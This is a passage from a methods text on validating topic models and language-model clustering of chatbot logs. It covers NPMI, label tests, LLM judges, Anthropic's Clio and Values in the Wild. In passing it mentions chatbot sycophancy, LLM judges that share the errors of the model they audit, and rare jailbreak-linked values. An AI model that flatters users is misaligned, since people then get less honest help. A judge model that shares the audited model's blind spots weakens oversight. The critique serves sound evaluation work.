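To estimate how often coherence scores would mislead a developer, Hoyle and colleagues repeatedly drew two random sets of fifty topics and treated them as the output of two competing models. In 31% to 48% of the cases where NPMI showed a significant difference, people's scores showed no meaningful difference. The rate varied with the article collection, the human task and the reference collection. Even the best alternative formula was wrong about a fifth of the time.

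Much of the mismatch came from rare words. One D-VAE topic from the Times began "inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr", abbreviations from company earnings reports. These words appear together so often that the topic's NPMI was 0.56, but people rated it only 1.6 out of 3. Another topic, "medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare, uninsured, patients", had an NPMI of 0.13. Its words are related, though they may not often fall within ten words of each other. People rated it 2.8, and 96% of them found the intruder. People said they knew the words more than 90% of the time for LDA and ETM topics, but only 70% of the time for D-VAE topics.

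Lau and colleagues had shown that NPMI matched human judgment for topics from older models, which seldom produced topics like the earnings reports. Developers then relied on NPMI for models that behaved differently, and at scores well above the range in the original experiment. They also used it to choose settings, which favors settings that raise the score, whether or not people find the topics clearer.

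Hoyle and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that many neural models use word embeddings. Embeddings encode much of the same information about neighboring words that NPMI measures, so a model that uses them could score well without describing the collection any better. This is plausible, but their own experiment gives it little support, because ETM, the only one of the three models that builds its topics from word embeddings, scored lowest on NPMI.

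The human tests may also explain part of the mismatch. When Hoyle and colleagues left out people who didn't know the words, D-VAE's human scores rose substantially. An accountant would probably recognize the earnings topic. Only 23% of people found the intruder in "bedroom, room, bath, taxes, year, market, listed, kitchen, broker, weeks", although anyone who reads newspaper property listings could explain the topic. Crowdworkers are therefore poor judges of topics meant for specialists. But even after the filtering, the automatic scores exaggerated the differences between models.

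*When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) still treats whether automatic scores match human judgment as an open question, particularly in specialized fields. It reports 2,335 human judgments on 18 topic models, collected using word intrusion and a second task in which the words came from either one topic or two easily confused ones. The second task can expose near-duplicate topics, which word intrusion may miss because each is coherent on its own.

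### Testing whether the label fits

Word intrusion does not test the name that a researcher gives a topic. In *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement*, the political scientists Luwei Ying, Jacob Montgomery and Brandon Stewart describe a topic whose top words include health, care, access, affordable and medicaid. A researcher could name it "healthcare" or "reproductive rights", and the choice would change the meaning of a finding that female legislators discuss it more. The three researchers also reviewed 20 articles mentioning topic models that three leading political science journals published between 2018 and early 2021. More than half gave only a list of keywords as evidence of what the topics meant.

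Ying and her coauthors therefore designed two tests of the labels themselves. In the first, a person reads a document and picks the best of four labels, one of which belongs to the document's main topic. In the second, three of the four labels belong to the document's top three topics, and the person has to find the one that doesn't.

The researchers tried the tests on a 100-topic model of 163,642 Facebook posts by U.S. senators, using two sets of labels. They wrote careful labels after reading 50 posts per topic, while research assistants wrote quick labels from keywords alone. For one topic, the researchers wrote "Student Loan/Debt" and the assistants wrote "Economy". All the posts in the tests were about domestic policy, but the wrong labels could come from domestic topics or from military and foreign ones. The table shows how often people answered correctly. Guessing would give 25%.

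| Task | Source of wrong labels | Careful labels | Quick labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best label | Domestic topics | 78.8% | 71.7% |
| Pick the best label | Military and foreign topics | 96.4% | 91.8% |
| Find the wrong label | Domestic topics | 70.3% | 49.0% |
| Find the wrong label | Military and foreign topics | 92.8% | 93.9% |

Labels written without reading any posts did as well as the careful ones when the wrong label was easy to spot. The quick labels did clearly worse only when people had to tell similar topics apart.

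*Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar effect with posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers named the clusters themselves and asked crowdworkers which labels fitted each post. When the choices were the model's top four labels, 81.9% of answers included at least one of the top two. When random labels replaced the third and fourth, the figure rose to 88.4%, although the posts and the top two labels were the same. An agreement rate therefore means little unless readers know what the alternatives were. Ying and her coauthors decline to set a pass mark, partly because some collections are harder to judge than others.

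Intrusion tests need the same care. *Tell, Don't Show* (2025), which used language models to find themes in literature, drew its intruders only from topics that ranked near the top for some other passage, so raters could not succeed just by spotting a junk topic.

An auditor could write a similar test for chatbot replies. Suppose a model has titled a cluster "Takes the user's side in a conflict". People who haven't seen the title read four replies and choose the one in which the chatbot treats the user differently:

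- "Your sister had no right to say that at dinner. You did nothing wrong."
- "Your landlord is taking advantage of you, and you have every reason to be angry."
- "Your roommate was rude, but she may have thought you had agreed to split the bill."
- "Your coach was unfair to you. Anyone in your position would have quit."

The third reply is the intruder. It comes from a neighboring cluster in which the chatbot offers the other person's point of view. All four replies are about a dispute and are similar in tone and length, so people have to notice what the chatbot is doing to spot it.

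The other three replies should be random members of the cluster, because using its most typical ones could completely hide members that don't belong. If 30% of the members don't belong, about 66% of items (1 − 0.7³) will contain at least one misfit besides the intruder, and people will often choose wrongly. To test the title, the auditor would show people a reply and the user's message and ask them to choose among the titles of four neighboring clusters. Neither test measures recall, so a good result would not validate the percentage an audit reports.

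Researchers can also choose the labels first. *Keyword Assisted Topic Models* (Eshima, Imai and Sasaki, 2020) presents keyATM, a method in which researchers name the topics they want to measure and supply a few keywords for each before fitting the model. The model treats each word in a named topic as coming either from the keyword list or from the full vocabulary, and estimates from the data how much weight the list should have. On a collection of congressional bills, keyATM's topics were easier to interpret than LDA's and matched human coding better. Naming topics in advance also prevents researchers from choosing a name to suit the result. But a topic can still drift away from its keywords, and Eshima and colleagues had crowdworkers check their topics with tasks that build on those of Ying and her coauthors.

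People can also check topics found in very large collections. Ha, Olsson and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of collective minds in online communities*, studied more than 400 million comments on five American news sites. They used BERTopic, which derives topics from embeddings, as many audits of chatbot conversations do. In five tasks, a representative U.S. sample of 1,022 people judged whether topics were coherent, whether the assigned topics described comments and headlines, and how similar pairs of topics and comments were. Ha and colleagues report that these judgments agreed strongly with the model.

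### Letting a language model do the reviewing

The main argument for replacing human reviewers is that they aren't very good at the job. In *Human-Interpretable Clustering of Short-Text Using Large Language Models*, Miller and Alexander (2024) clustered 38,639 Twitter profiles of people who had mentioned Donald Trump. Three methods produced ten clusters each, and the researchers made ten more by assigning profiles at random. They showed 39 people the top words and 20 sample profiles from each of a method's clusters and asked them to name the cluster, or to write "None" if they couldn't. They then gave ChatGPT the same task 39 times.

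Miller and Alexander measured how interpretable a cluster was by the most common word in its names:

interpretability = times the most common word appears / number of names

A cluster scores 0.67 if 26 of its 39 names contain "family". By this measure and by how distinct the names were, ChatGPT broadly agreed with the human reviewers about which clustering method worked best, but standard coherence scores had little correlation with people's ratings.

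In some respects ChatGPT did better than the reviewers. The reviewers rated the top words of the random clusters as quite coherent, probably because people easily see patterns in noise. They also gave these clusters more varied names than ChatGPT did, although the clusters had no real differences. Most reviewers couldn't name a cluster of general self-descriptions, but ChatGPT named it appropriately. ChatGPT did worse on a cluster distinguished by its emojis, because it named the cluster after what the profiles were about. Miller and Alexander conclude that language models can both create clusters and validate them.

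The evidence for this is weaker than it may seem. Running one model 39 times mostly measures whether it gives the same answer each time, and Miller and Alexander acknowledge that this raises ChatGPT's scores. ChatGPT also named the random clusters fairly consistently, perhaps because everyone in the data had mentioned Trump and almost any 20 profiles would look political. So a consistent name doesn't prove that a cluster is real. It also doesn't show that the name fits most of the members, which is what the label tests measure.

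NPMI also had strong evidence behind it, from two collections and 18 sets of topics, but it stopped matching human judgment once developers applied it to new kinds of topics and began to select for high scores. Miller and Alexander's evidence comes from one collection of very short texts and an older version of ChatGPT. Current models are much stronger and may well handle the emoji cluster correctly, but agreement with people could change with each new judge and each new way of making clusters.

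A language model has an advantage over NPMI because it can read the documents instead of just counting neighboring words. It would probably recognize that the Medicaid topic is coherent and interpret the earnings abbreviations correctly. Interpreting the abbreviations helps when checking whether a label is accurate, but it may lead the model to overestimate how well ordinary readers will understand the topic.

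The larger danger in an audit is that the judge may share the mistakes of the model it is checking, much as Llama applied Schroeder and colleagues' codebook more like GPT-4 than like people. In a system such as Clio, a model that approves the cluster titles may misread the same sarcasm as the model that wrote them. The judge should therefore at least read the original conversations and not the summaries. (Graders that score a chatbot's behavior raise the same problem.)

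Developers of topic models have begun to use language models this way. *S2WTM* (2025) introduces a new topic model and has a language model rate its topics and find intruder words, as a "proxy for human interpretability". The new model did best on both tasks. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) has a language model read a document and choose which of two topic models describes it better, and combines many such choices into a ranking. This is closer to a label test, because the judge compares topics with actual text. In one setup, on a collection of bills, older models based on word lists beat the paper's new ones. The paper attributes this to how the judge responded to the new models' topic descriptions, which suggests that the ranking can depend on wording as well as on topic quality.

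*Bridging the Evaluation Gap* (2025) includes adversarial tests in its framework for language-model judges. An auditor could similarly test the judge on random clusters, as Miller and Alexander did, and on real clusters with titles swapped between neighbors. If the judge accepts 95% of the correct titles but also 60% of the swapped ones, its acceptance is weak evidence that a title is correct. People should take the same label test on a sample of the clusters, and repeat it whenever the auditor changes the judge or the clustering method.

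## Clio: clustering a million Claude conversations

Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on a million Claude.ai conversations from one week in October 2024. The largest category, web and mobile app development, made up more than 10% of them. Anthropic still uses the tool, and Google researchers have built related ones, so much of what the public knows about chatbot use depends on this method.

### From one conversation to a tree of categories

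How conversations are sampled affects the percentages. For the million-conversation study, Tamkin and colleagues drew conversations at random. For a study of differences between languages, they drew Claude's replies at random and then removed duplicate conversations, so a conversation with 20 replies was up to 20 times as likely to be included as one with a single reply.

Clio then extracts facets, which are attributes of a conversation. Software computes some directly, such as the number of messages. For others, a small, cheap model (Claude 3 Haiku) reads the conversation and answers a question, such as what the user's overall request is. The answer can be at most two sentences long and must leave out names and other proper nouns. One facet is a score from 1 to 5 for how concerning the conversation is for safety.

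An embedding model turns each written answer into 768 numbers, and k-means groups the answers. Because only the answer reaches this step, the wording of the question largely determines the clusters. Asking about the user's prompting style would group the same conversations quite differently from asking about the topic. The number of clusters depends on the sample size and can reach many thousands. Tamkin and colleagues withhold the exact numbers because publishing them could show abusers how much coordinated activity would escape notice. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot reproduce the clusters.

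A larger model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) reads 50 random summaries from inside a cluster and the 50 nearest summaries from outside it. It then writes a description and a name of at most ten words, which should distinguish the cluster from its neighbors. Including the neighbors is sensible because quick labels for the senators' Facebook posts failed mainly when people had to tell similar topics apart.

Claude then arranges the clusters in a tree. It proposes broader categories for groups of about 40 neighboring clusters, merges duplicates, assigns every cluster to the best-fitting category, and renames each category to match its contents. It repeats this until the top level has few enough categories to browse.

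Tamkin and colleagues show Clio's output for several conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. One user wanted a caption for a clip about why small businesses should use video marketing. The summary changed this to digital marketing, but the mistake did no harm because the conversation still landed in a cluster about social media captions. Higher levels of the hierarchy lose more detail. A philosophical question about what is real and a question about graphics-card use both ended up under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields", a category so broad that a reader would learn almost nothing from its percentage of conversations.

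Clio has four privacy filters. The summarizing model leaves out private details, Clio drops clusters with too few accounts or conversations, the titling model is instructed to omit private details, and another model removes any cluster whose description still contains them. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The filters may also cause Clio to miss some clusters, such as conversations about a particular politician or company.

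Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49. That many conversations contain roughly as much text as the Senate speeches that Quinn and colleagues studied.

### What the reviewers checked

Anthropic's reviewers checked each step by hand. About half of the material came from random conversations and the rest from conversations that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged as potentially harmful.

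| Output | Amount reviewed | Accurate, random | Accurate, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 200 conversations | 93% | 98% |
| Cluster titles | 183 clusters, 5,904 assignments | 99% | 96% |
| Titles of broader categories | 183 categories, 1,094 assignments | 95% | 99% |

Tamkin and colleagues' main accuracy figure for summaries is 96%, the average of the two halves. For ordinary traffic, 93% is the better figure, but it comes from only 100 conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. Most errors occurred in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. When some requests were more harmful than others, the summary typically kept the harmful ones, so counts based on these summaries will tend to miss harmless side requests.

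All of this was label review, in which raters saw a conversation together with Claude's summary and said whether the summary "accurately reflects the exchange". In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, showing people a model's labels roughly doubled their agreement with the model. The effect may be smaller here, because checking a two-sentence summary against a conversation is easier than choosing among 20 labels, but Tamkin and colleagues did not measure it. They also do not report how many raters took part or how often they agreed, so readers cannot tell whether a figure reflects a consensus or one person's opinion.

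Reviewers looked at about 32 conversations per cluster and found that an average of 3% did not clearly belong. A cluster about business case studies, for example, might include a request to analyze a stock. Tamkin and colleagues illustrate these errors by comparing cluster titles with summaries. If the reviewers also worked from summaries, the 3% does not count errors in the summaries themselves. In that case, assuming the two kinds of error are independent, about 90% of ordinary conversations (0.93 × 0.97) would have both an accurate summary and a suitable cluster.

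The 3% figure also measures only precision. Reviewers examined the conversations inside a cluster but did not search other clusters for ones it had missed. Such misses are possible because, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge, several clusters may describe the same behavior. Suppose "Edit resignation letters" holds 100 conversations and a near-duplicate, "Write notices to employers", holds another 60. Every conversation could fit its cluster's title, yet anyone who looked up only the first cluster would miss more than a third of the resignation letters.

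The reviewers gave the same 200 conversations concern scores from 1 to 5, and their scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.84 with Claude's. Spearman's correlation compares how two raters order the same items. It is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

This result is weaker than it looks, because half of the sample was flagged conversations. Suppose a reviewer and Claude both gave all 100 random conversations a 1 and spread the 100 flagged ones evenly over the scores from 2 to 5, with no relation between their scores for the flagged ones. The correlation would still be about 0.86. Real scores are unlikely to be so extreme, but a correlation of 0.84 could come mostly from telling flagged conversations from random ones. A rank correlation also ignores the level of the scores. If Claude had scored every conversation one point higher than the reviewer did, the correlation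 would be 1.

Tamkin and colleagues chose a correlation because they use the scores only for comparison. They then treat the scores as ground truth to look for errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers, which are separate models that flag harmful conversations. The concern scores and the classifiers' flag rates, averaged by cluster, had a correlation of 0.71. In clusters where the two differed, the researchers found that the classifiers had wrongly flagged help with résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. These findings are convincing because anyone can see that a game character's statistics are harmless. The same scores would be poor evidence for a claim that a certain percentage of conversations is "very concerning".

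### Rebuilding a known set of topics

Reviewing one step at a time can miss errors that build up across steps, so Tamkin and colleagues also tested the whole pipeline on invented conversations whose topics they knew. They wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had Claude divide each into narrower ones. Claude then wrote user messages for these narrower categories, in 15 languages and with varying length and tone, and a reply to each message. This produced 19,476 conversations, and a second set of 19,488 covered 18 concerning categories, such as drug manufacturing.

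Clio summarized and clustered the conversations without knowing the categories. Claude then matched each cluster to the closest broad category on the original list. This put 94% of the ordinary conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. The figure for the concerning conversations was 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to overlapping categories, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice, and partly to Claude's evasiveness on concerning subjects. That evasiveness probably made the invented conversations worse too.

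The test does rule out some serious failures. Accuracy on the ordinary set ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English, so accuracy does not drop sharply outside English. Invented conversations also let researchers test sensitive subjects without exposing anyone's data.

But Claude reached 94% by choosing from a list of the correct categories, so the figure doesn't measure how accurately Clio discovers categories. A cluster about comparing stock indexes is easy to place when "financial planning and investment" is on the list. In actual use, Clio has to come up with that category itself.

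Tamkin and colleagues also ran that harder version, but they checked the results only by eye and found them mostly sensible. Clio put most of the book discussions in two categories, one about literary works and one about global politics, culture and society. It put a significant fraction of the geopolitics questions under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". Anyone who used that tree to estimate the share of conversations about geopolitics would underestimate it.

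A score for this comparison exists. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) considers every pair of texts and checks whether two groupings agree on keeping the pair together or apart. Like kappa, it corrects for chance:

ARI = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (maximum agreement − expected agreement)

In *CALLIOPE*, Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) use this index to compare discovered topics with existing labels, such as 77 types of question that bank customers ask. They caution that a low score doesn't necessarily mean the topics are bad. If the existing labels divide film reviews into positive and negative, a good set of topics based on genre will score badly.

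The invented conversations were also easier than real ones. Claude wrote both the conversations and the summaries, and it wrote each conversation to fit a single narrow topic. Anthropic later estimated that roughly 10% of real Claude.ai conversations span several topics, and these were the hardest to summarize. Real users also write unclear messages, such as "how can solve gpu consume" from WildChat. For real traffic, 94% is probably closer to an upper limit than to an estimate.

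Real topics also vary widely in size, while the test had about 1,000 conversations for each of its 20 categories. Suppose one of 20 categories makes up only 0.1% of real traffic, and 6% of the conversations in each of the others are misclassified, spread evenly across the remaining categories. About 0.3% of all conversations would then be put in the rare category by mistake. Its reported share would be about 0.4%, four times its true share, even though overall accuracy would still be 94%.

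A harder version of the test would use topics of very unequal size and mix two topics in some conversations. People, or another company's model, would write the messages. The researchers would give Clio no list of categories and score the ones it finds.

### Two runs, two sets of clusters

K-means starts from randomly chosen centers, so a second run can produce different clusters from the same data. Tamkin and colleagues report no test of how much Clio's clusters depend on the random start or on k. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) confirms that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters and warns that differences in cluster size may be due to chance. It gives no figure for how much the runs differ.

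Measuring this takes little effort and no human reading. *Modeling Discourse Profiles in Climate Misinformation Discourse* (2026) sorted comments into 21 clusters from ten random starts, and the average ARI between runs was 0.74. Even after it merged the clusters into six broad profiles and a leftover group, only 82.8% of the assignments agreed between runs, so roughly one comment in six changed groups because of the random start alone. With thousands of clusters, each one would probably be even less stable. Changing the model adds further variation, which other researchers have since tested with 48 codebooks from eight models.

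An audit could repeat its clustering ten times and report the range beside each percentage. If the share of conversations about resignation letters varies between 0.2% and 0.5% from run to run, a rise from 0.3% to 0.4% between two months is no evidence of a change.

### The method since 2024

Anthropic's researchers later used Clio to study the values that Claude expresses and the ways it may disempower users. Anthropic (2026) described a trial in which three outside groups designed their own studies with the tool, since renamed Anthropic Insights. The groups came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each studied about 250,000 conversations but received only cluster descriptions and counts.

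The written guidance for these groups is much more cautious than the 2024 paper. Anthropic notes that the original accuracy figures cover only clusters about the topic of a conversation. Nobody had validated clusters that judge Claude's behavior or a user's emotions, so researchers should not, for example, cite the 97% accuracy for cluster assignments as evidence about a sycophancy cluster.

The guidance also describes how the wording of a question can produce misleading answers. If researchers ask for a criticism of every conversation, Claude will find something to criticize in each one. In a made-up example, a question about users' attitudes to running leads Claude to decide that someone who asks for book recommendations prefers to sit still. Anthropic recommends always allowing an answer such as "nothing notable". It removed one question from the Oxford results because it strongly suspected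 that the wording had produced misleading clusters.

Cluster titles can be exaggerated too. The titling prompt encourages Claude to name harms clearly, which helps staff find abuse but also leads Claude to label ordinary agreement "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic therefore advises researchers to use fixed categories to measure how common something is, and to use clusters only to see what each category contains.

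METR checked Claude's judgments against outside data. To measure how much time coding agents save, it had Claude estimate how long tasks would take without AI. It tested these estimates on tasks from an earlier study in which developers' actual times were known, and found that the estimates correlated with the actual times. This is evidence of convergent validity, but the correlation would be the same if Claude overestimated every task by 50%, and the time savings would then look too large.

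Accuracy matters most for very small percentages. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) draws on 250,000 conversations from one week. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of US conversations, and requests that broke the company's election rules made up about 0.002%. If those percentages refer to the whole sample, they correspond to about 25 and 5 conversations. A model that wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000 would produce 25 false cases. For figures this small, staff need to read every flagged conversation, which they could do in an afternoon.

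*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), by Google researchers, mainly changes how the method protects privacy. It adds differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the published results would be almost equally likely with or without any one conversation. To achieve this, it adds random noise to the clustering and the counts, and a model titles each cluster from a noisy list of common keywords. Liu and colleagues tested quality by comparing the results with those of a simplified Clio, which they used in place of ground truth. A good score therefore means that Urania's results resemble Clio's, including any mistakes.

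Calliope, the newer system from Cohen and colleagues, drops embeddings altogether. A model extracts keywords from each conversation, proposes topics based on the most common ones, and then assigns each conversation to a topic or to none. This is closer to coding with a codebook, because the model compares each conversation's summary with a list of named topics. K-means has no way to leave a conversation out. (A study of ChatGPT use in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), instead removed the 5% to 9% of conversations that fitted no topic after running k-means.)

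Cohen and colleagues also adapted Chang and colleagues' intrusion test to use whole conversations instead of words, and ran a second test in which a judge matched conversations to cluster descriptions. Calliope did about as well as Urania on the intrusion test and much better on the matching test, which suggests that its main advantage is in describing clusters. However, the judge in both tests was a language model, and the texts came from public datasets rather than private chatbot logs. People took part only in a third test, in which they compared the output of two methods side by side.

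In the most recent large application, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million conversations in which people used Google's Gemini to make or edit images. A model answered 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation, and the researchers saw none of the prompts or images. To their surprise, the most common feature of educational requests was that they included people. They suggest that anatomy drawings or hands in repair guides may explain this, but acknowledge that there could be other reasons. Reading 50 of the requests would probably show whether the explanation is right or the model misinterpreted the question, but nobody can read the conversations.

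### Privacy and the people who could check

Tamkin and colleagues give several reasons for limiting human reading. Users tell chatbots private things about their lives and work, reviewers may have to read distressing material, and there are far too many conversations to read. These are good reasons not to have people read a million conversations, but they don't explain why the checks in the 2024 paper were label reviews, since Anthropic's reviewers had already read 200 conversations. The reviewers could have answered Clio's question about each conversation before seeing Claude's answer, and someone else could then have judged whether the two answers described the same request. Users would have lost almost no additional privacy.

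Privacy is a bigger obstacle for outsiders, who have to take the company's word for the results. Software also can't protect users' privacy completely. In *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz tested a local copy of Clio with invented medical chats and concluded that its layered privacy checks were insufficient. However, an outside audit arranged by Anthropic identified no users in the data from the company's 2026 trial.

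Researchers can avoid the problem by using conversations that people have agreed to share, as Anthropic did when it checked its sycophancy grader on chats sent through the feedback button. Those chats may not be typical, but researchers can partly correct for that by weighting them to match a random sample. If relationship advice makes up 5% of the shared conversations but 10% of the random ones, each shared conversation about relationships should count double. Weighting doesn't help if the people who share conversations about relationships get different answers from those who don't.

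Another advantage of donated logs is that researchers can ask the volunteers who exported them what they were trying to do, which Clio cannot reliably infer from the text. But donors are likely to differ from typical users, and many will first delete their most embarrassing conversations, which may be the ones an audit of harmful behavior needs. Their chats can also contain private details about friends and relatives who never agreed to take part. In a related program, Anthropic interviews Claude users who agree to take part. It may combine their answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude and, depending on their choices, share the answers with outside researchers.

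Public collections such as WildChat are the easiest to check. Its creators offered free access to OpenAI's models and published the conversations, so any number of coders can read the same ones and others can repeat their work. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) shows how much more researchers can report when the texts are public. People rated model-written names for clusters of posts on Bluesky, a social network, at an average of 4.58 out of 5. Pairs of ratings matched exactly 63.4% of the time and differed by at most one point 95.7% of the time. This was still label review, because the raters saw each name beside a summary and up to ten posts, with no wrong names to choose from.

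Results from public collections of chatbot conversations may not carry over to Claude's traffic, because the people in those conversations want different things. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat, they found a large share of requests for prompts to use with the image generator Midjourney. Another public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, contained more attempts to test the limits of AI models. The outside groups in Anthropic's 2026 trial tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the conversations. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

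WildChat is therefore a good place to find badly worded questions and to train coders, but it cannot show how often a model mislabels private conversations. To measure that, a company could have a few authorized people code several hundred randomly chosen conversations blind, using a codebook that outside researchers had already tested on WildChat. It could then publish only counts of how often the coders agreed with one another and with the model in each category, combining rare categories to avoid exposing anyone.

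## Values in the Wild: 3,307 values attributed to Claude

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) used Clio's pipeline to find and count the values in Claude's replies. Clio's published accuracy figures concern what a conversation is about. Values are harder to check, because two careful readers can reasonably disagree about which ones a reply expresses. Later studies have reused the paper's list of values, so any errors in it could spread.

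### Extracting values from replies

"Values in the Wild" used a random sample of 700,000 Claude.ai conversations from about a week in February 2025, most of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, first rated how much judgment each conversation required, because a reply that only states a fact leaves little room for values. The scale had four levels, from purely objective ("What's the capital of France?") to purely subjective ("Should I change careers?"). The researchers kept the two subjective levels, which left 308,210 conversations, or 44% of the sample. Their percentages for individual values are shares of this subset, not of all traffic.

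"Values in the Wild" defines a value as "any normative consideration that appears to influence an AI response", where normative means concerned with what is good or desirable. The definition covers what a reader can observe in the text, not what goes on inside the model. Suppose a user complains that their job doesn't match the role they were promised. Claude expresses "personal agency" if it suggests reshaping the role, and "professional growth" if it suggests using the situation to learn new skills.

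Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracted the values. It was instructed to look for user values that the reply endorses and helps to achieve, values that the reply promotes through its own choices, considerations that it adds, and values implied when it redirects a request. The model wrote two or three sentences of reasoning and then, with no list to choose from, named each value in one to four words or wrote "none".

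"Values in the Wild" found an average of 4.0 values per conversation, and none in 1.4% of conversations. The most common were "helpfulness" (23.4%), "professionalism" (22.9%) and "transparency" (17.4%). Three-quarters of the 3,307 values each appeared in less than 0.04% of conversations, or fewer than about 125.

The wording of the prompt greatly affected such counts. To protect privacy, the prompt for identifying users' values covered only those the user stated outright, and it yielded values in 45% of conversations. Another prompt, for classifying how Claude responded to users' values, also covered strongly implied ones and yielded values in 64% of the same conversations.

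### Five groups, requested in advance

Huang and colleagues grouped the values by meaning to make the list manageable. They used k-means and a model that proposed and named broader categories. This produced 266 small clusters, 26 larger ones and five top-level ones.

| Top-level group | Share of all value mentions |
|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% |
| Epistemic (concerning knowledge) | 22.2% |
| Social | 21.4% |
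| Protective | 13.9% |
| Personal | 11.1% |

There are five top-level groups because the researchers asked for five. The algorithm takes the number of top-level groups and the number of levels as inputs, then calculates target sizes for the levels in between. The researchers would have got eight groups if they had asked for eight, so the number is not evidence that Claude's values come in five kinds.

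The researchers then reviewed every cluster by hand and rewrote names and descriptions that were unclear, wordy or inaccurate. This probably improved them, since people tend to write better labels when they read what they are naming. However, the validation appendix reports no test in which anyone else matched values to the finished names.

Huang and colleagues report that practical and epistemic values make up more than half of all mentions. That majority depends on how a few ambiguous values are classified. "Transparency" appears in 17.4% of conversations, so at 4.0 values per conversation it accounts for about 4.4% of all mentions. It could be called epistemic, because it concerns what Claude knows, or social, because it concerns honest dealing. If it is now in the practical or epistemic group, moving it out of both would cut their combined share from 53.6% to about 49%.

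### What 98.8% agreement means

Anthropic did not let people read the sampled conversations, so to validate the method, six annotators reviewed the model's output on other conversations, which users had submitted as feedback. They checked the subjectivity filter on 90 conversations and found that it classified 97.8% correctly. They checked the extraction prompts on 80.

| Output | Judged to correspond to human judgment |
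|---|---|
| Claude's values | 98.8% |
| Values Claude states explicitly | 98.8% |
| User's values | 93.8% |
| How Claude responds to the user's values | 90.0% |

A rate of 98.8% on 80 conversations means that the annotators accepted 79 and rejected one. The Wilson interval shows how far the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from the observed one:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

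Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of conversations, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 79/80 and n = 80, the interval runs from 93.3% to 99.8%. Huang and colleagues report the result as 98.8% ± 3.3%, which would imply an upper limit of 102.1%. The 3.3 is half the width of the Wilson interval, which is centered at 96.5%.

The interval accounts for sampling error, but not for lenient reviewers or for differences between ordinary conversations and those that users submit as feedback. It also provides almost no information about rare values. Huang and colleagues found a few undesirable values, such as "dominance" and "amorality", mostly in about 0.01% of conversations. A value that rare has less than a 1% chance of turning up in 80 conversations. The researchers sensibly treated these cases as leads to possible jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules)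 and passed them to safety teams.

The annotators also judged each list of values as a whole, and a typical list had about four. If three values were right and the fourth was doubtful, one annotator might accept the list and another reject it. Huang and colleagues didn't test interrater reliability, which they name as a limitation, so it is unknown how much the 98.8% depends on who reviewed the lists.

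The score for response type may be lower because the test was stricter. That prompt offered seven defined options, including "mild support" and "strong support", so an annotator could point to a better answer. This was harder to do with a free list of values, which had no such definitions. The annotators had particular trouble telling degrees of support apart.

### Why reviewers agree more than blind coders

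Blind coders would have scored much lower on these conversations, partly because coders can use different words for the same value. One might write "personal agency" and another "self-determination" for the same reply, and an exact comparison would count that as a disagreement. Huang and colleagues point out that a person would rarely produce exactly the model's list, so they gave annotators a looser test. Annotators were told to think of the values they would have named, then check that the model's list covered them well and that its reasoning inferred neither too much nor too little from the conversation.

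This is better than asking whether a list looks acceptable, because it directs attention to values missing from the list. But unless annotators write down their own list first, the model's list can shape what they think they would have said, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The annotators also saw the model's reasoning, which may have made a doubtful value easier to accept.

Researchers cannot correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount, as an experiment by Schroeder and colleagues shows. In it, people labeled conversation excerpts with or without a model's suggestions. The table gives GPT-4's F1 score for four of the labels, measured first against the labels of people who worked alone and then against those of people who saw its suggestions.

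| Label | People working alone | People who saw GPT-4's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion of post-pandemic future | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Did not vaccinate | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Trust, rapport and relationships | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Health education and support | 0.20 | 0.76 |

The first and third labels look equally reliable after label review, but without suggestions, people mostly agreed with GPT-4 about the first and mostly disagreed with it about the third. Low scores have more room to rise, but a reader who has only the right-hand column still can't see that the two labels differed.

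Label review also failed to distinguish between models. Llama and GPT-4 each scored an average of 0.79 against people who had seen that model's suggestions. Yet the two models often chose different labels, so people were endorsing different answers depending on which model's suggestions they saw. Telling them that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference.

The suggestions also didn't save time. People took 54 seconds per excerpt on their own and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, partly because they also had to answer a question about how helpful the suggestions were. If reviewing suggestions is no faster than coding from scratch, there is less reason to accept weaker evidence.

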